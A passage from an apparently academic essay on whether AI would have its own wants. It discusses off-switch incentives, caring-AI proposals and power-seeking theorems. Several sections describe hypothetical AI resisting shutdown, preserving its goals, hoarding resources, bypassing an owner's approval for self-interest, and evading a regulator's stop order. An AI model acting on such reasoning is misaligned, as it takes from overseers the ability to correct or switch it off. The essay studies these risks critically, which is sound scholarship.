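Asking is worth 3 more than booking at once, entirely because it avoids the bookings that Harriet would have hated. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always makes the choice that is best for her, the robot never loses by asking. It strictly gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either well or badly for her.

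The result depends on the robot treating Harriet's decision as information about what she wants. Suppose lightning, rather than Harriet, had a 50 per cent chance of cutting the robot's power while it waited. Lightning would stop good and bad bookings alike, so waiting would be worth 2, half of the 4 the robot could expect from booking at once. The robot defers to Harriet because she knows something it doesn't, and because it wants what is best for her.

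That robot wants nothing for itself. As an illustration that is not from the paper, suppose the hotel pays a commission into an account the robot controls, and the robot wants money for itself. Let the commission be worth *s* to the robot, on the same scale as Harriet's gains and losses. If the robot books at once, it always gets the commission, so booking is worth 4 + *s*. If it asks first, it gets the commission only when she agrees, so asking is worth 7 + 0.7*s*.

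When *s* is 5, booking at once is worth 9 and asking is worth 10.5, so the robot still asks. When *s* is 20, booking at once is worth 24 and asking is worth only 21, so it books without asking. The change comes at *s* = 10, the harm that an unwanted booking does to Harriet. Above that point, the robot gains more from an unwanted booking than she loses.

The robot's preference model is the same throughout. With the large commission, the robot still believes there is a 30 per cent chance she would refuse, and it bypasses her anyway. If it were instead 90 per cent sure that she would like the room, it would still stop asking at the same threshold, *s* = 10. The want for money changes its behaviour, and that want would have to come from somewhere other than the preference model. This is the core of Russell's reply to a warning like Zhao's.

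The example also suggests that a small self-interested motive need not be disastrous in a machine that cares about people too. If the commission is worth less than 10, the robot behaves like the altruistic one. But that threshold depends on Harriet's judgement. If she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, it drops to about 5.9, because asking her protects her less well.

### A predictor with no goals

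The off-switch robot still has an objective and still chooses between actions. A more complete separation would keep the predictions and remove the objective. In a 2025 paper, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a design, which they call "Scientist AI". One part of the system would produce theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would give its answers as probabilities and pursue no goals in the world.

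Someone could ask such a system how likely the envious brother is to sell his bonds if his brother's shares go up. It might answer 80 per cent, but it would not then place an order. For safety, it is deliberately designed only to predict wants. Bengio and his colleagues hope that it could help with scientific research and act as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an AI agent carried out an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, regardless of how much the agent wanted to carry it out, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

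However, somebody still has to decide what to do with the predictions. A short program could repeatedly query the Scientist AI for the most profitable trade and place it. The combined system would then pursue money, even though the Scientist AI itself wants nothing. The 2025 paper also presents a research plan, not a finished system. It makes a good case that understanding human wants doesn't require having wants, but only experiments can show whether developers can train a very capable predictor that stays free of goals.

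### When people are irrational

Russell's third principle is hard to apply because people often act against their own preferences. The Go champion Lee Sedol played at least one move that lost him a game against the program AlphaGo. Russell points out that it would be wrong to infer that Lee wanted to lose. He wanted to win but couldn't calculate far enough ahead. To draw the right conclusion, a machine has to account for the limits of human thinking as well as the moves.

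Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants, because it also depends on how the person turns wants into actions. Suppose the envious brother sells his safe bonds whenever his brother's shares rise. Three explanations fit these sales. He may want to be the richer of the two and be pursuing that sensibly. He may care only about his own wealth but panic at news of his brother's success. In principle, he could even want to be poor and pursue that goal very badly.

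More data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, because each can be adjusted to fit whatever he does next. Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, isn't enough either. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does at every moment, mistakes included. A machine therefore needs assumptions about how people go wrong, and it can't get these from behaviour alone.

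Russell accepts part of this. He calls for research in psychology and neuroscience to help machines infer preferences from behaviour, and he notes that people can do this with each other to some extent, with a little guidance from biology. People can also use their own minds to simulate other people's, which machines can't do. But if Armstrong and Mindermann are right, behaviour cannot be the only source of information about preferences, and designers will have to supply the missing assumptions.

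The objection casts doubt on whether the machine would serve the right want, but it is no reason to think the machine would develop a want of its own. If the assistant concluded that its owner secretly wanted to be poor, it might give away his savings. That would be terrible for him, but the assistant would be doing it for his sake.

### When the robot becomes confident

The incentive to ask also shrinks as the robot learns. With a 70 per cent chance that Harriet would like the room, asking is worth 3 more than booking at once. With a 99 per cent chance, it is worth only 0.1 more. Asking would always keep some advantage if Harriet never made mistakes, but people do. In this example, the robot gains by asking only if the chance that Harriet answers wrongly is smaller than the chance that the booking is bad for her. She must therefore be right more than 70 per cent of the time when the robot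 is 70 per cent confident, and more than 99 per cent of the time when it is 99 per cent confident.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a milder form of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, but the same tension appears. They also think a robot should sometimes defer less. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They add that a user may still need to stop a robot that has perfect information about her preferences, because she may know a fact about the world that it lacks.

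The toddler example is convincing because everyone can see that the car knows better. It is harder to be sure that a very capable machine knows better than an adult. Russell told his TED audience that the machine would grow more certain only as it grew more correct. That is true only if it interprets human behaviour correctly, which Armstrong and Mindermann's result puts in doubt. A machine with a mistaken theory of human error could become confident and wrong, and would then override people for what it took to be their own good.

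### Spite, envy and rank

Even a machine that understood people perfectly would have to decide what to do about their nastier preferences. Russell describes these with a formula in which Alice's overall satisfaction is her own well-being plus Bob's well-being multiplied by a "caring factor". If the factor is positive, she is glad when Bob does well; if it is zero, she is selfish; and if it is negative, she is more satisfied when he suffers, even if she gains nothing else. With a factor of −0.5, a machine could raise Alice's satisfaction by 5 points by lowering Bob's well-being by 10.

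Russell thinks that such preferences are common, mainly because of envy and pride. The envious brother has them, as do people who want a house or a medal partly because others don't have one. A machine can't satisfy all such people, because they can't all be ahead of one another. The economist John Harsanyi argued that we should ignore sadism, envy, resentment and malice when we add up people's preferences. Russell is inclined to agree, at least for outright sadism, and would let designers put a cautious "thumb on the scales". He is less sure about envy, because a woman who loves her brother but also envies him may behave just like one who loves him only a little, and because some of what looks like envy may be essential to people's self-respect.

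This is hard to reconcile with his refusal to put in values. A machine can learn from the brother's behaviour that he is envious, but somebody has to decide whether his envy should count, because the machine can't learn that from his behaviour. In his reply to Gardels, Russell said that a person's right to life outweighs, "every time", somebody else's religious belief that requires killing them. Most people will agree with him, but that is still a value, and he would want the machine to respect it.

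Counting everybody's preferences equally is also a value, and it would not suit most buyers. Russell imagines Harriet coming home from work hungry and asking her robot for dinner. The robot tells her that people in Somalia need its help more urgently, and leaves. Russell concludes that a household robot would need some loyalty to its owner, but the more loyal it is, the more it matters what its owner wants.

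An assistant could help one brother ruin the other without being envious itself or caring about its own rank, but the harm to the ruined brother would be the same. Distinguishing between serving a want and having it helps developers identify where a danger comes from, but it doesn't protect anyone from a machine that faithfully serves a spiteful owner.

A machine might also satisfy people by changing what they want, since some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Russell believes that recommendation algorithms on social media already do something like this when they push users towards more predictable tastes. He told Quanta Magazine that machines could learn people's "meta-preferences", their preferences about which changes to their preferences are acceptable. The brother, for example, might be happy to become less envious through a long talk with his mother, but furious to find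 that his assistant had been editing his news.

### How developers build today's models

Russell's argument describes machines that hardly anyone has built. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) wrote that almost all current AI systems came from the standard model. Two years earlier, he had told 80,000 Hours that the new edition of his own textbook rejected the standard model in its opening chapters but still taught methods that assume a known objective in its technical chapters. In 2022, he also expected the field to turn back over the following decade from end-to-end deep learning, in which one large network learns a whole task from data, to systems with separate parts that people can understand. That has not happened so far, and the leading AI systems are still large neural networks.

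Developers use people's preferences to train language models. In one common form of post-training, people rate the model's answers, a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. This procedure resembles Russell's third principle. However, Russell says his approach differs from the standard one mainly because his machine keeps learning about human preferences while it acts. In this form of post-training, the developers settle the reward in advance. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the finished model has "whatever people prefer" as its objective, or that it remains uncertain about what that is.

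Russell told 80,000 Hours that many machines trained by reinforcement learning contain no representation of their objective. They therefore can't be uncertain whether it is the right one, unlike the off-switch robot, which asks Harriet because it is uncertain.

The original argument also assumes that designers decide what the machine wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that misalignment in AI arises entirely from the gap between what people know about their own preferences and what the machine knows. If people could describe the correct reward function, they could program it in. Developers of language models can't do this directly and have to rely on training. Training could produce a model that understands what people want very well but has also picked up a want of its own, like the robot's want for money.

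## The case for giving AI human-like care and values

A machine that faithfully serves a spiteful owner will help him ruin his brother. A machine that cared about both brothers would refuse, because it would itself want both of them to do well. Several Chinese researchers and philosophers hope to build machines with such wants, as do Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the AI company Anthropic. Unlike Zhao Tingyang, who would keep human-like motives out of machines altogether, they would include some from the better part of human nature.

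### Zeng Yi's proposal

Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has one of the most detailed plans. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Feifei Zhao and colleagues (2025) borrow from the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming. They write that an untrained AI contains neither good nor evil, and that training on human data puts in both. Developers then use human feedback to teach the system to know good from evil. They doubt that this can work because, they argue, knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and a machine can think only if it has a sense of self. So they want to start by giving AI self-awareness, which Zhao Tingyang would forbid.

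The last step rests on little more than Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", which shows at most that whoever thinks exists. It leaves open whether a thinker needs a sense of self first.

Zeng and colleagues' biological argument is better. They adopt the view that morality in mammals began as care for offspring and spread to mates, kin and the wider group, and they want machines to develop in a similar way. A machine would first learn to sense its own body and notice how its actions affect others. It would then learn to infer what others think and empathize with them, and they expect moral intuition and moral reasoning to develop from this. They compare the process to teaching a child and want to begin while people can still control AI. Zeng said in an interview with People's Daily (2026) that training on human feedback would probably fail with a superintelligence. He thought it safer for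 such a system to develop empathy and altruism itself than to rely only on values instilled from outside.

Zeng and his co-authors point out that a machine that understands other minds can also deceive them better. In addition to empathy, they would keep automated checks on the machine's values, set red lines it may not cross, and leave the final decision to humans.

More surprisingly, Zeng and colleagues see no reason why a superintelligence should keep to conventional human values in the long run, and they expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. People and machines would then work out common values together, and human values would have to change too. Yet they also hope the superintelligence will stay "fundamentally human-centric" and discard human selfishness. That hope is hard to reconcile with their expectations, since a machine that asks for a right to exist already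 has a self-interested motive. They concede that nothing guarantees harmony between people and machines.

### Family affection and a fragile body

If society fails to avoid creating conscious machines, Gan Chunsong wants them to have family affection. His Confucianism gives him a reason to want this, because Confucian ethics begins with duties inside the family and extends them outwards, much as care spreads in Zeng's account. But a robot has no parents or children, so somebody would have to decide who counts as its family. Gan also worries that AI and biotechnology will disrupt human birth and kinship, which would weaken the model he wants machines to follow.

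Zhang Xianglong, another philosopher in the Berggruen dialogues, sees the "seeds of consciousness" in deep learning, because such systems learn for themselves. He wants people to tame AI with kindness, compassion and a wisdom that comes from living through time. His practical advice is mainly to revive families and Confucian communities, and he says less about how a machine would acquire their kindness.

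In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xia Yonghong (2025) of Beijing Normal University doubts that anyone can put human values into a machine from outside. Xia notes that much of what people know about behaving well is unwritten, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift. Nurses learn patience partly through their hands, by adjusting to a patient's small signals. People can tell what matters in a situation because they have bodies with needs. Xia infers that a machine will grasp values only if it has a vulnerable body that it must work to maintain. Such a machine would form its own values, which might be hostile to people.

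Xia therefore proposes "value symbiosis", in which humans and machines benefit from each other's existence and recognise each other's values. To reduce competition, machines might live in deserts and do dangerous work, while people wrote poetry and produced the machines' electricity. But he argues that shared interests would not be enough, because people have also fought over religion and ideology. Machines would need empathy too, so that each side could understand values it did not hold.

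Xia's proposal introduces much of the danger it has to address, because a machine that must maintain a fragile body has a stake in its own survival. Language models have also learned much common sense from text without having bodies, which weakens his reason for giving machines bodies. And people would have little control over the machines if they could offer them only electricity. Xia recognizes this problem and says designers must not let a superintelligence master the production of every resource or become more versatile than people. It is hard to see how a system kept within those limits would still be a superintelligence. Xia does not choose between alignment and symbiosis, and thinks they suit different stages of technology.

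### Hinton's mothers

Hinton gave his version in 2025, in the TMTPost interview *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a much less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Evolution did a lot to make this possible. A mother can't bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for being nice to the baby, and she genuinely cares about it. Hinton wants developers to build superintelligent machines that care about people more than about themselves. He expects technology executives to dislike the idea because they picture AI as a brilliant assistant and themselves as its boss, whereas he pictures people as the babies.

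Hinton's proposal completes an argument that Zeng and others also make in part. If a machine serves people only because they can retrain it or switch it off, it has no reason to keep serving them once it is strong enough to stop them from doing so. Rules will not restrain it either, because it can delete or reinterpret them. *From "Values Calibration" to "Shared Values Calibration"* (Liu, 2023) gives the example of a robot that gets around a law protecting humans by changing its definition of "human". But a machine would want to keep its own motives. Hinton says that most mothers would refuse to turn off their maternal instincts if they could, because they know it would be bad for the baby. For the same reason, a machine that cared about people would not remove that care, even if it could rewrite its own code.

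The first step is a good objection to controlling a machine by threats. It does not apply to Russell's purely altruistic machine, which does not need to feel anything like a mother's love. The argument therefore supports giving a machine a basic concern for people, but giving it emotion and a sense of self needs further defence.

The last step applies to bad motives as well as good ones. An envious machine that could edit its own code would keep its envy, because losing it would not help the machine get ahead of its rivals. A machine would also keep care that is slightly wrong, such as care for people's comfort with no regard for their freedom. Developers would have to get the motive right before the machine became too strong to correct, which is one reason Zeng wants to start early.

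Liu thinks that a strong AI would find out about its implanted empathy anyway, because researchers publish their methods and even their code. He is probably right, but the machine would not necessarily stop caring as a result. Mothers can learn about the hormones that bond them to their babies and still care about them. The discovery would matter if the machine already had another motive that its care was holding back.

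### Agents trained to help

Zeng's group tested a simple form of care in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The setting comes from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. A simulated agent moves around a small grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 0.01 for every step. It can also smash the vats next to it. In some layouts another character is trapped in a vat, and the environment gives no points for a rescue.

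The researchers added a penalty for lasting damage and a reward for empathy. To calculate the second, the agent uses its own experience to estimate how well it could do from any position, under many randomly chosen goals. It then puts itself in the other character's position. For each random goal *i*, it compares the value *Q* of that position if it takes an action with the value if it does nothing:

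*Q*ᵢ(other's position, action) − *Q*ᵢ(other's position, no action)

The average of these differences is the empathy reward. The agent can get stuck in a vat itself, which gives it the experience it needs to judge that being in one is bad. Over the last hundred training episodes, it rescued the trapped character at these rates:

| Position of the trapped character | Task reward only | Plus damage penalty | Plus empathy reward | Plus both |
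|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a vat on the short route to the goal | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| In a vat away from the route | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Near an empty vat, which the agent can spare by taking a detour | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

In the first layout, the agent that cared only about its task rescued almost everyone as a side effect of smashing its way to the goal. In the other layouts, where reaching the goal did not also free people, only the agents with the empathy reward helped. The empathy reward did not make agents careful in general. In a layout with an empty vat and nobody to save, the agent with the empathy reward but no damage penalty nearly always smashed the vat.

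Tong and colleagues call the altruism intrinsic, but they wrote the empathy reward and chose its weight. The agent loses only a few hundredths of a point by taking a detour, so it sacrifices little. They admit that the grid is too simple and that the agent doesn't have to understand morality. The agent also judges what is good for the other character by its own experience, which works when both dislike being stuck in vats. A superintelligence that had never been hungry or lonely would learn less about people this way.

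*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) reports a second experiment, in which simulated agents had to keep their own internal states in balance and could share food. They shared reliably only when their states were coupled, so that one agent's need also disturbed the other's state. Perceiving a partner's need did not by itself lead to sharing. This result fits both Russell's separation of knowing from wanting and Zeng's view that care needs more than knowledge.

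A weakness of coupling is that an agent that helps because another's distress upsets it could also feel better by looking away. Similarly, a mother could stop the sound of crying by wearing earplugs instead of feeding her baby. The first two items on Hinton's list give her a reason to end the noise, but only the third, that she genuinely cares, gives her a reason to feed a baby who has gone quiet. Zeng's group modeled this more emotional kind of empathy in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024). In their artificial neural network, seeing another's distress activates the agent's own distress and lowers a simulated dopamine signal. Agents with more empathy were more willing to interrupt their own tasks to help. This result matches findings about people, but it does not show what the agents would do if they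 could switch off the signal.

### Rivalry, fear and favouritism

Liu, who later became Zeng's co-author, objected in 2023 that proposals like Zeng's select love and empathy but leave out hatred, fear and prejudice, which are just as large a part of human emotion. He thinks an AI needs to know about these too, so that it can recognise the intention behind a request to fill a sugar bottle with arsenic and put it in the cupboard.

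But a machine can recognise a poisoner's intention without hating anyone, just as criminologists can in Russell's example. Tong's agents show that a designer can add concern for others without adding envy, at least in a small world where the designer writes the rewards. Developers of language models start from human text, which contains all these feelings together. Hinton suggests choosing that text more carefully. He wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, and he would also keep them out of the training data, though he doesn't expect this to solve the whole problem.

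Favouritism is harder to remove because it is part of what makes parental love useful as a model. A mother looks after her own baby first. Zhao Feifei's team acknowledge that empathy can favour relatives and members of one's own group. Some Confucians defend graded care, in which people owe more to their parents than to strangers, and Gan's proposal for family affection in AI would bring this into machines. A maternal AI built by one country might treat that country's citizens as its children and everyone else as a threat to them. Hinton says other AI mothers would restrain a rogue one, but they would do so only if they also cared about her victims.

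Designers may also have a practical reason to make care selective. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted altruistic agents that others could not exploit. Each agent learns about its relationships with the others and adjusts its gifts accordingly. This is sensible among strangers who may cheat. But if a superintelligence's generosity depended on how people treated it, people who wanted to correct it would be poorly protected.

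### Accepting correction

The mother in Hinton's analogy does not obey her baby. The baby can get milk by crying, but she won't let it keep playing with a knife. An AI that cared about people in this way would not harm them on purpose, but it might overrule them whenever it thought it knew better. Hinton accepts this loss of control. He expects a kill switch to fail anyway, because a superintelligence could persuade whoever controlled the switch not to use it.

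Zeng and colleagues are less willing to give up control. They admit that a machine acting on its own sense of justice may judge a moral dilemma differently from people, and they want human supervisors to settle such cases. They argue that care makes this supervision more meaningful, because a machine that understands why people's safety matters will do more than follow instructions superficially. Like the off-switch robot, a caring machine that was unsure what is good for people would have a reason to accept correction, but would lose that reason as it grew confident.

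Anthropic tries to avoid depending on such doubts. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its language model, Claude, describing the character it wants training to produce. The company considered training the model to care only about conforming to some outside authority, but decided against it because a model that ever rejected conformity would have no other ethical grounding. Anthropic also argued that people have experience with human-like minds and very little with alien ones.

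The constitution therefore asks Claude to have good values of its own but, for now, to give even higher priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude may object to something it finds wrong and refuse to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage work or resist retraining to get its way. Anthropic wants this priority to hold even when Claude is confident in its judgement, and accepts that Claude might hold back as a result when defiance would have been right.

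This plan is more cautious than Hinton's. People can still correct the model if its care turns out badly, and its care may still restrain it if its respect for oversight fails. But a fault in training could damage both at once. The constitution describes Anthropic's aims, and only tests of the model can show how far training has achieved them.

### Who chooses the values

Russell refuses to put values into machines, but anyone who wants a caring machine has to choose what it should care about. Hinton says that aligning AI with human values is like drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles, because people disagree so much. He would reply that care requires less agreement, since a mother can want two quarrelling children to do well without taking either side. But parents disagree about what it means for a child to do well, and the AI would need some view on that. Anthropic has written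 its view down, so people can at least read it and object.

Zeng answers that people and superintelligent machines should settle the values together. Liu had earlier recommended something similar, and his example shows how this could go wrong for people. He argued that a strong AI would have little reason to accept human-centred aims such as protecting human dignity, so he proposed aims that both sides could accept: exploring, changing and creating. He also suggested measuring each person's value by how much of these they do. That would rate an explorer above someone who is content but too ill to explore, a ranking that a mother who cared about her children would not make among them.

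## Self-interested conduct that needs no human-like wants

Many AI researchers think a machine without greed, fear of death or any other human desire might still hoard resources and resist anyone who tried to stop it. If its only job were to calculate the digits of pi, for example, more computers and more time would let it produce more digits. A machine with no wants of its own might also act greedily because its owner is greedy. If either is possible, keeping human wants out of a machine is not enough to make it safe.

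### Means to almost any end

A harmless goal does not guarantee a harmless system, as Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He thought sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

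Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument the form that philosophers now usually discuss. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His instrumental convergence thesis is that a few means, such as resources and continued operation, would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The pi machine has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to counting grains of sand, because it would then stop calculating digits. Like Russell's coffee-fetching machine, it also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

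This differs from a human survival instinct because people usually value their own survival for its own sake, whereas the pi machine values it only as a means. Since a program can copy itself, Bostrom thinks that keeping its final goal may matter more than preserving any particular copy. The pi machine could accept deletion if a faster machine took over the work, which would not console a person who feared death. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

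Much human hoarding is about status, but Bostrom argues that even a machine with no social life could have reason to keep acquiring resources. Extra matter and energy could always go into faster computing, backups or defences. Even a machine that only had to make 32 paperclips could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had really made 32. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the machine would keep going if it had no other goal and checking had no downside. If it gave even slight weight to saving electricity, it would stop fairly soon.

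### One outcome against three

Some researchers dismissed these worries as a projection of human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to derive the conclusion without relying on psychology. They described a machine that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and asked which actions would earn the most reward under the majority of possible reward assignments.

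A simpler case than any of theirs shows the idea. The envious brother is about to switch off his assistant. If he does, his money stays where it is. If the assistant stays on, it can move all the money permanently into bonds, shares or gold. Nobody knows which of these four outcomes the assistant values most, so suppose that each gets a value between 0 and 1, drawn at random in the same way. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest value, so three times in four the best outcome is one that the assistant can reach only by staying on.

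Turner and colleagues prove their theorems without drawing rewards at random. They take any set of rewards and count the ways to assign them to the states. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and one of the investments gets it in the other 18. Whenever being off is best, swapping its reward with that of bonds makes staying on best.

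They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it like this:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the machine can collect over time starting from state *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in that state, which the formula subtracts because the machine can't change it. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. The average is over all the reward functions being considered. With random values between 0 and 1, the assistant has a power of 1/2 when it is off, because the average value of one random outcome is 1/2. While it is on and still able to choose, its power is 3/4, the average value of the best of three.

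Turner and colleagues also considered the video game Pac-Man without its usual scoring. For most rewards that could replace the score, a player that maximises its long-run average reward avoids being killed immediately by a ghost, because a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. They conclude that this tendency comes from the structure of the environment. They only conjecture that such machines would gather resources at other agents' expense, and say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

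### What the counting leaves out

The figure of three in four describes an observer's ignorance about the assistant. Developers don't choose a machine's values at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, supports this point with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would greatly increase the number of swaps that produce a criminal without making him any more likely to be one. He thinks a superintelligence with even imperfect moral learning would be in a similar position.

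The result also depends on how one counts outcomes. Suppose the designer gives the assistant ten "off" states that differ only in the picture left on the screen. Ten of the thirteen outcomes are now "off" states, so the best outcome is one of them about 77 per cent of the time. Yet nobody would expect the extra pictures to make a machine more willing to be switched off. Thorstad's version replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the machine can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the counting argument works, most machines would choose Dreamland and the danger would be easy to fix. But if a sensible machine would treat all those states as more or less the same, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. A defender could reply that the differences between bonds, shares and gold matter to many goals, while those between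 screensavers don't. That seems right, but it relies on an assumption about what machines care about, which the theorem was supposed to avoid.

Turner and colleagues proved their results for machines that choose perfectly, and they concede that even superhuman trained systems rarely do. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the theory to learned behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another extension, by Krakovna and Kramar, who argued in 2023 that an agent whose learned goal fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But *The Veto Variable* also notes that Turner has since argued that trained systems don't optimise reward. If he is right, a theorem about how to earn the most reward is little help in understanding a language model that was trained with reward but doesn't seek it.

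Bostrom also moves quickly from the claim that something would help agents to the claim that they are likely to pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a similar point about what an agent would have to give up. Being a billionaire would help him, but he won't try to become one because he values his time more. And a machine that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

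Gallow then grants Bostrom the assumption of random desires. One of his cases works much like the assistant's. Each day, a machine can take the prize on offer, which ends the game, or wait for a different one. It will very probably wait on the first day, since one of the many later prizes is probably better. Gallow therefore agrees that random desires favour keeping choices open, but he shows that they don't always favour survival. In another game, a machine can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which lets it choose again if it survives. Roulette offers more choices, so, all else being equal, a machine with random desires will tend to choose it.

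He also finds that such a machine would often be biased towards preserving its desires. This gives some support to Hinton's idea that a machine which cared about people would keep caring about them, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper by three philosophers, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards acquiring resources or technology. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim might not predict much, partly because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

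These objections are strong against the claim that nearly every advanced machine will try to take control from humanity. They are weaker against the claim that a machine could act selfishly without human desires, which requires only that some machines have suitable goals in suitable situations. Thorstad's bank example counts against leaving human values out of a machine. He refrains from robbing the bank because he cares about other people and fairness. The pi machine cares about neither, so if robbing a bank would pay for more computers, only the practical risks would deter it. Thorstad would reply that developers are unlikely to build such a machine, since language models already show a good deal of moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a machine can know the right answer without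 being motivated by it, so GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about what it would do.

### Whether drives require evolution

S. Abbas Raza, founding editor of the website 3QuarksDaily, thinks that machines won't have purposes of their own. His short essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) argues that billions of years of evolution made people value survival and reproduction. A programmed AI would have only the values its programmers chose, and they could easily prevent it from changing the basic ones. Copying the structure of the human brain wouldn't change this, since human emotions are suited to a human body and a machine would need very different things to survive. Raza thinks a machine could develop its own desires only through a long process of reproduction, variation and natural selection.

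Raza may well be right that a machine with no evolutionary history won't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom largely agrees. He would not be surprised if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury and its offspring, because it would have evolved, but he thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of them. His argument for self-preservation requires only a goal and the ability to plan, and the programmers can be the ones who choose the goal. Raza thinks they would then have nothing to worry about, but a goal that people choose can still have results they don't want, as King Midas's wish did.

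The chess computer Deep Blue looked from the outside as if it wanted to win, but it was only searching for winning moves. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Garry Kasparov, who found one of its pawn sacrifices "wonderful and extremely human". Deep Blue took no pleasure in chess and had no wish to prove itself. Protecting its queen was a kind of instrumental goal, because a queen helps to win games, and it would sacrifice the queen when that helped more. It did nothing to protect its power supply, because its calculations covered only the chessboard. To protect itself in the same way, a machine would need to include itself and its off switch in its calculations.

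Raza's picture of programmers choosing an AI's values also fits language models badly. Developers train these models on text written by people, whose motives evolved, so the models might pick up evolved motives without having evolved themselves. Raza's second route to AI, copying a human brain digitally, raises a similar possibility. Bostrom thinks an accurate copy might inherit at least some of the person's motives, although the copying could corrupt them.

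### Greed on someone else's behalf

Raza doesn't think intelligent weapons would threaten humanity more than existing weapons do, because they would only carry out their makers' intentions. Jennifer Zhu Scott, a technology investor and associate fellow of the London think tank Chatham House, sees human intentions as the problem. *AI's Risks Come From People, Not Killer Robots* (2019), her column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin Global, describes AI as a neutral tool that can amplify human greed and inequality. She asks readers to imagine two children taking the same exam, one relying on her memory and the other with access to Google, perhaps through a chip in her brain. Wealthy families would buy such advantages, and most people use an unfair advantage when they have one.

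Two months later, Caixin published Zhu Scott's *Combining AI's Power With Self-Centered Human Nature Could Be Dangerous*, which Chatham House republished the next day. She argues that people imagine human-like robots taking over because they project themselves onto machines, which she considers a kind of narcissism. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaStar had already baffled the world's best players with their unorthodox style, and she expects a superintelligence to be stranger still. She points out that machines were known to improve themselves, but that nobody had shown they sought to perpetuate themselves. Humans do, and they tell stories about the afterlife and immortality pills. She therefore fears a "fatal combination" of self-centred human nature and a superintelligence that rapidly improves itself.

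Her opinion of human desires is about as low as Zhao's, but she worries mainly about the people who will use or join with the machines. However, "combination" covers symbiosis, augmented brains, cyborgs and uploads, which are digital copies of a person's mind. An upload of the envious brother would be a machine that envied his brother, while an ordinary assistant working for him would not.

That assistant could still behave much like an envious person. Suppose each brother wants to be the richer one, and each has an assistant that serves him faithfully. The assistants outbid each other, take bigger risks and hide their plans. Someone who saw only the trades would think the assistants were greedy and secretive, though neither wants money for itself.

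They could also resist being stopped. If the stock exchange ordered one assistant to stop trading and its owner wanted it to continue, it would have a reason to evade the order. But it would stop at once if its owner asked. He might therefore test it, find it obedient, and conclude that it was safe, even though nobody else could stop it.

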